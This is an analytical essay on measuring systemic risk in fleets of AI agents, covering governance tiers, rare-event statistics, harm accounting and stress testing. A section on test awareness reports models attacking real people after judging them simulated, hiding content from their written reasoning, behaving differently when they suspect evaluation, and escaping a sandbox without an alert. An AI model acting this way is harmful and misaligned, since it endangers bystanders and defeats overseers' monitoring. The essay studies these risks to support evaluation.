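Who could collect the logs depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their August 2026 report for an Australian government department, distinguish three tiers:

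| Tier | Who sets the rules | Who could record the links |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | The members, if the rules require it |
| Open environments | No central authority | Nobody for the whole system |

The last column is an inference from the tiers, but it fits the report's main conclusion that controls move further beyond an organisation's reach with each tier. A bank could probably measure the reproduction number among its own agents today, but it could not do so for agents that meet strangers on the open internet, where a large outbreak would be hardest to stop. The framework helps organisations and policymakers work out who can act on each risk, but it doesn't calculate the size of the risk.

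Analysts can also trace particular routes to harm instead of mapping every link. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers that keep processes within limits. Analysts list unsafe control actions and work out how each could occur. One hazard in the study is that safeguards no longer match the abilities of the model in use. The system must then detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

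A framework from August 2026 uses STPA to trace manipulated AI trading advice into the UK's settlement system, which exchanges securities for money after a trade. For example, a false news story might change an agent's advice and, through clients' orders, leave sellers unable to deliver what they sold. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) considers similar starting points, in which an attacker manipulates the information that agents read, attacks an agent directly, or uses a compromised agent to disturb other traders.

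STPA can find routes that don't appear in any log of messages between agents, such as news stories and market prices. But it doesn't estimate how often problems spread along a route, so it can show which entries in an adjacency matrix should be nonzero but not how large they should be.

### Harms without a common price

Nagaraj and Lee describe three fleets of agents to show how much the harms can differ. Coding agents can cause outages, lose data or weaken security. Triage agents in a clinic can injure patients, expose their records or misjudge how urgent a case is. Financial agents can lose money, expose data or break rules.

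Adding up such harms requires a weight for each, and the weights can determine which fleet looks safer. Suppose one triage fleet causes one wrong treatment and 1,000 leaked records a year, while another causes three wrong treatments and 200 leaked records. The first fleet is less harmful overall only if one wrong treatment counts for more than 400 leaked records.

Nagaraj and Lee avoid the price by keeping a separate figure for each harm. For harms that someone can reverse, the figure is the active exposure minus the safeguards available to contain it, both in the same unit. Their illustrative example, scaled up by 100, could describe agents that make payments and staff who can reverse them:

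| | Ordinary conditions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Payments at risk per hour | 30 | 220 |
| Payments that staff can reverse per hour | 150 | 60 |
| Exposure minus safeguards | −120 | +160 |

The attack raises exposure and weakens the safeguards at the same time, so a measurement from ordinary days would have the wrong sign.

If each harm has a separate figure, one fleet can be ranked above another only if it is at least as good on every harm. Neither of the two triage fleets meets that condition, so they cannot be ranked. A regulator could still set a limit for each harm, although setting a strict limit on one and a loose limit on another would imply a view about their relative importance.

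Subtraction makes no sense for irreversible harms, so Nagaraj and Lee cap their probability instead. A regulator then has to verify that a probability is very small, rather than put a value on the harm.

### Rare events and short-lived models

Suppose the ceiling for a fleet-wide failure is 1 in 10,000 per day. If the true probability is p and days are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n days is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is no higher than 1 in 10,000, an operator needs a quiet record that would have at most a 5% chance of occurring at that probability:

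n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) = 29,956 days, or about 82 years.

A single failure during that time would extend the requirement to about 47,400 days, or 130 years.

No model stays in use for that long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1. On November 11, 71 days later, Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing the next version's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

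| Days without a failure | Highest daily probability still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 71 | 4.1% |
| 365 | 0.82% |
| 3,650 | 0.08% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

After 71 days without a common shock, the daily probability of one could still be anywhere from zero to about 4.1%. If the shock costs each agent 1 unit and agents have no other losses, the lower bound on the fleet's 95% expected shortfall could be anywhere from 0 to 0.83 units per agent. The 71 days are also only weak evidence that a fleet is safe. A fleet with a daily failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.3% chance of getting through them without a failure, and a fleet with a daily probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 93.1% chance.

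Watching many fleets at once helps only if they fail independently. A hundred separate fleets would provide 30,000 fleet-days in 300 days. If they all ran on the same model, a bad update would hit all of them on the same day, so the record for that kind of failure would still be 300 days long.

Earlier evidence keeps some value when a new version is released, because the new version may keep much of the old one's training and safeguards. But someone has to decide how much of the evidence carries over. If every replacement halves the value of all earlier data and replacements come every 71 days, the record can never be worth more than 142 days of data. The plausible daily probability then could not fall below 2.1%, however long the operator waited.

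Correlation between agents may also rise from one model version to the next, since more capable models tend to act more alike. A correlation measured on last year's models could therefore be too low for this year's. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, coordination improved prices when the agents' shared reasoning was accurate, but was harmful when they shared misinformation. Nagaraj and Lee recommend validating the whole fleet again whenever a shared model changes version.

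These figures are correct only if someone notices and reports every failure. If each failure had only a 50% chance of being recorded, the 30,000 quiet days would become 60,000. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that banks lack protocols for reporting failures of AI models, so under-reporting is likely.

Nagaraj and Lee accept that an operator may have seen "zero or one fleet-wide events in an entire history". They recommend taking assumed values from experts and stress scenarios, and analysing how much the result changes with those values. This seems the only honest choice for now, but it makes the most important number in the calculation partly a judgement.

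### Agents that suspect a test

A stress test simulates a rare event instead of waiting for one. This works fairly well for banks because a bank's loans are the same whether or not anyone is testing them, but an AI model can behave differently if its inputs look like a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

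In 96% of runs in a single pre-deployment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is being tested or acting differently. The figure doesn't cover other models or ordinary use.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), examines Anthropic's own audit of the same model, which used a stricter standard. A judging model found that signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic reports almost nothing about the effect of this awareness, including whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

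Without that information, a stress test result can mean very different things. Suppose agents fail in 20 of 1,000 test runs, a rate of 2%. If awareness affected 430 runs and prevented every failure in them, all 20 failures came from the other 570 runs, and the failure rate without awareness is 3.5%. If it prevented every failure in 960 runs, all 20 came from the other 40, and the rate is 50%. If awareness instead caused all 20 failures, the rate without it could be zero.

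Awareness of being tested could plausibly cause failures, because a model may take risks it believes are harmless. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

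Evaluators often look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, which may not show all of it. According to the same news report, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. AISI has no data on how common this is in ordinary use. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

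Refusals can also distort test results. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can do), 45% of the escape attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model, whose safeguards AISI had switched off for this test, refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. Whether a stress test should use 45% or 16% depends on whether a deployed agent would refuse.

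These results all concern single models. A fleet may be harder to deceive, because one suspicious agent can tell the rest. If each of 50 agents has an independent 10% chance of noticing that a market crash is staged, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will notice.

More realistic tests are the usual remedy. AISI has built a tool that simulates the environments models really work in. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic is also trying to make its tests more realistic but admits that its ways of measuring models' awareness of being tested are imperfect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

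Experiments may have to be realistic even in small details. Nagaraj and Lee describe a herding experiment in which Hansen and Lee reversed only the colours of the signals, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. The instructions still stated the probabilities in full, but about a quarter of all decisions became outright errors.

An operator could avoid some of these problems by causing a small real disturbance, such as switching off one data source for 1% of its agents during normal work. Because the disturbance would be real, the agents could not dismiss it as staged. This method is acceptable only for disturbances that do little damage, so operators could not use it to study the events that matter most.

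### Influence or a shared cause

Suppose the operator records losses that rise across the whole fleet on certain days. The agents may be copying one another, or a common shock may be hitting them all. The next table shows two very large fleets whose records would look the same. In the first, agents ignore each other, lose 0.2 units on average by themselves, and lose 2 more in a common shock. In the second, agents follow one another with λ at 0.5, lose 0.1 by themselves, and lose 1 more in the shock.

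| Average loss per agent | Agents ignore each other | Agents follow each other |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Day with a shock | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary day, influence removed | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Day with a shock, influence removed | 2.2 | 1.1 |

As with banks' share prices, a longer record might not show which case applies, but the remedies differ. Stopping agents from following each other would halve the losses in the second fleet but would not reduce them in the first.

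The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, and doesn't know how mirrors work, cannot tell which one causes the other to move. Similarly, an agent's behaviour moving with the group's average doesn't show that the group influences the agent, because the average is made up of the agents' own behaviour. Nagaraj and Lee note that contagion leaves a similar pattern in fleet-wide totals, so there are three explanations to separate, not two.

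They argue that this requires an experiment. An operator could randomly divide the fleet into groups and stop agents from reading each other's messages in half of the groups, while leaving the model, tools and news unchanged. On ordinary days, the average loss would stay at 0.2 in the first fleet and fall to 0.1 in the second. The operator could therefore estimate λ without waiting for a shock.

Random assignment matters because groups that already exchange many messages may do so because, for example, they have the hardest tasks. They would then fail more often even if the messages did no harm. In a market, agents would still influence each other through prices if their messages were blocked, so the operator would have to vary how strongly they react to price movements.

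Nagaraj and Lee suggest testing whether agents follow each other more under stress by repeating the herding experiment with tighter time limits, conflicting information, or instructions that penalize an agent more for being wrong alone. If λ did not change under these conditions, their theorem about agents that follow each other more under stress would have no practical importance.

A regulator that cannot run experiments could compare many fleets instead. If influence matters, knowing how freely a fleet's agents can message each other should improve predictions of its risk in data not used to fit the predictions. Nagaraj and Lee consider an improvement informative, but they consider the lack of one weak evidence against influence, because the measure of messaging may be poor or there may be too few fleets.

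### Comparing two estimates of the same risk

Supervisors often check a detailed calculation of banks' losses against a simpler prediction from a few economic indicators. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this method to agents. Their bottom-up figure, R, combines the exposure and safeguards of every agent. Their top-down figure predicts R from observable drivers, x, such as how common attacks are, how heavily the fleet relies on one model, how many steps agents take between human checks, and how long ago anyone validated the model. Kohli's fragility index is also a top-down figure.

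Their Theorem 2.13 states that the best possible prediction is the average of R among all situations with the same drivers, E[R | x]. Here "best" means having the smallest average squared error. The variation in R then splits into two parts:

Var(R) = Var(E[R | x]) + E[Var(R | x)].

The first part is what the drivers explain, and the second is the residual. The two figures always agree if and only if the residual is zero, that is, when the drivers fully determine R.

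In a numerical example from Nagaraj and Lee, three drivers contribute 1.74 to the variance of R and random noise contributes 0.09, so the drivers explain 95% of the variance. They then add a hidden channel, such as a shared supplier that nobody listed among the drivers, which contributes another 1.44. The residual rises to 1.53, and the share explained falls to 53%. They interpret such a gap as a measurement of the missing channel and recommend investigating it instead of adjusting the figures until they match.

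The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that a hidden channel causes the gap. Noise with a variance of 1.53 would produce exactly the same gap without one. An analyst would need to know how much noise to expect before attributing the gap to a hidden channel. Even then, the gap wouldn't show whether the channel was a common cause, contagion or influence between agents.

Agreement between the two figures can also be misleading. R is itself a calculation, and it may leave out the same supplier as the drivers. In the example, the drivers would then explain 95% of the variance in R, but both figures would miss a channel responsible for 44% of the variation in the true risk. Agreement is therefore reassuring only if the people who produced the two figures used separate information.

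A hidden channel can also be correlated with an observed driver. If fleets that rely on one model also tend to share a cloud provider, the prediction may work well without any data on providers. It would fail once operators diversified their models but kept the same provider, because the predicted risk would fall while the shared exposure to the provider remained.

Fitting the top-down prediction requires records of real incidents. Politicians have begun asking questions whose answers would depend on such records. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding among AI trading agents at registered brokerages.
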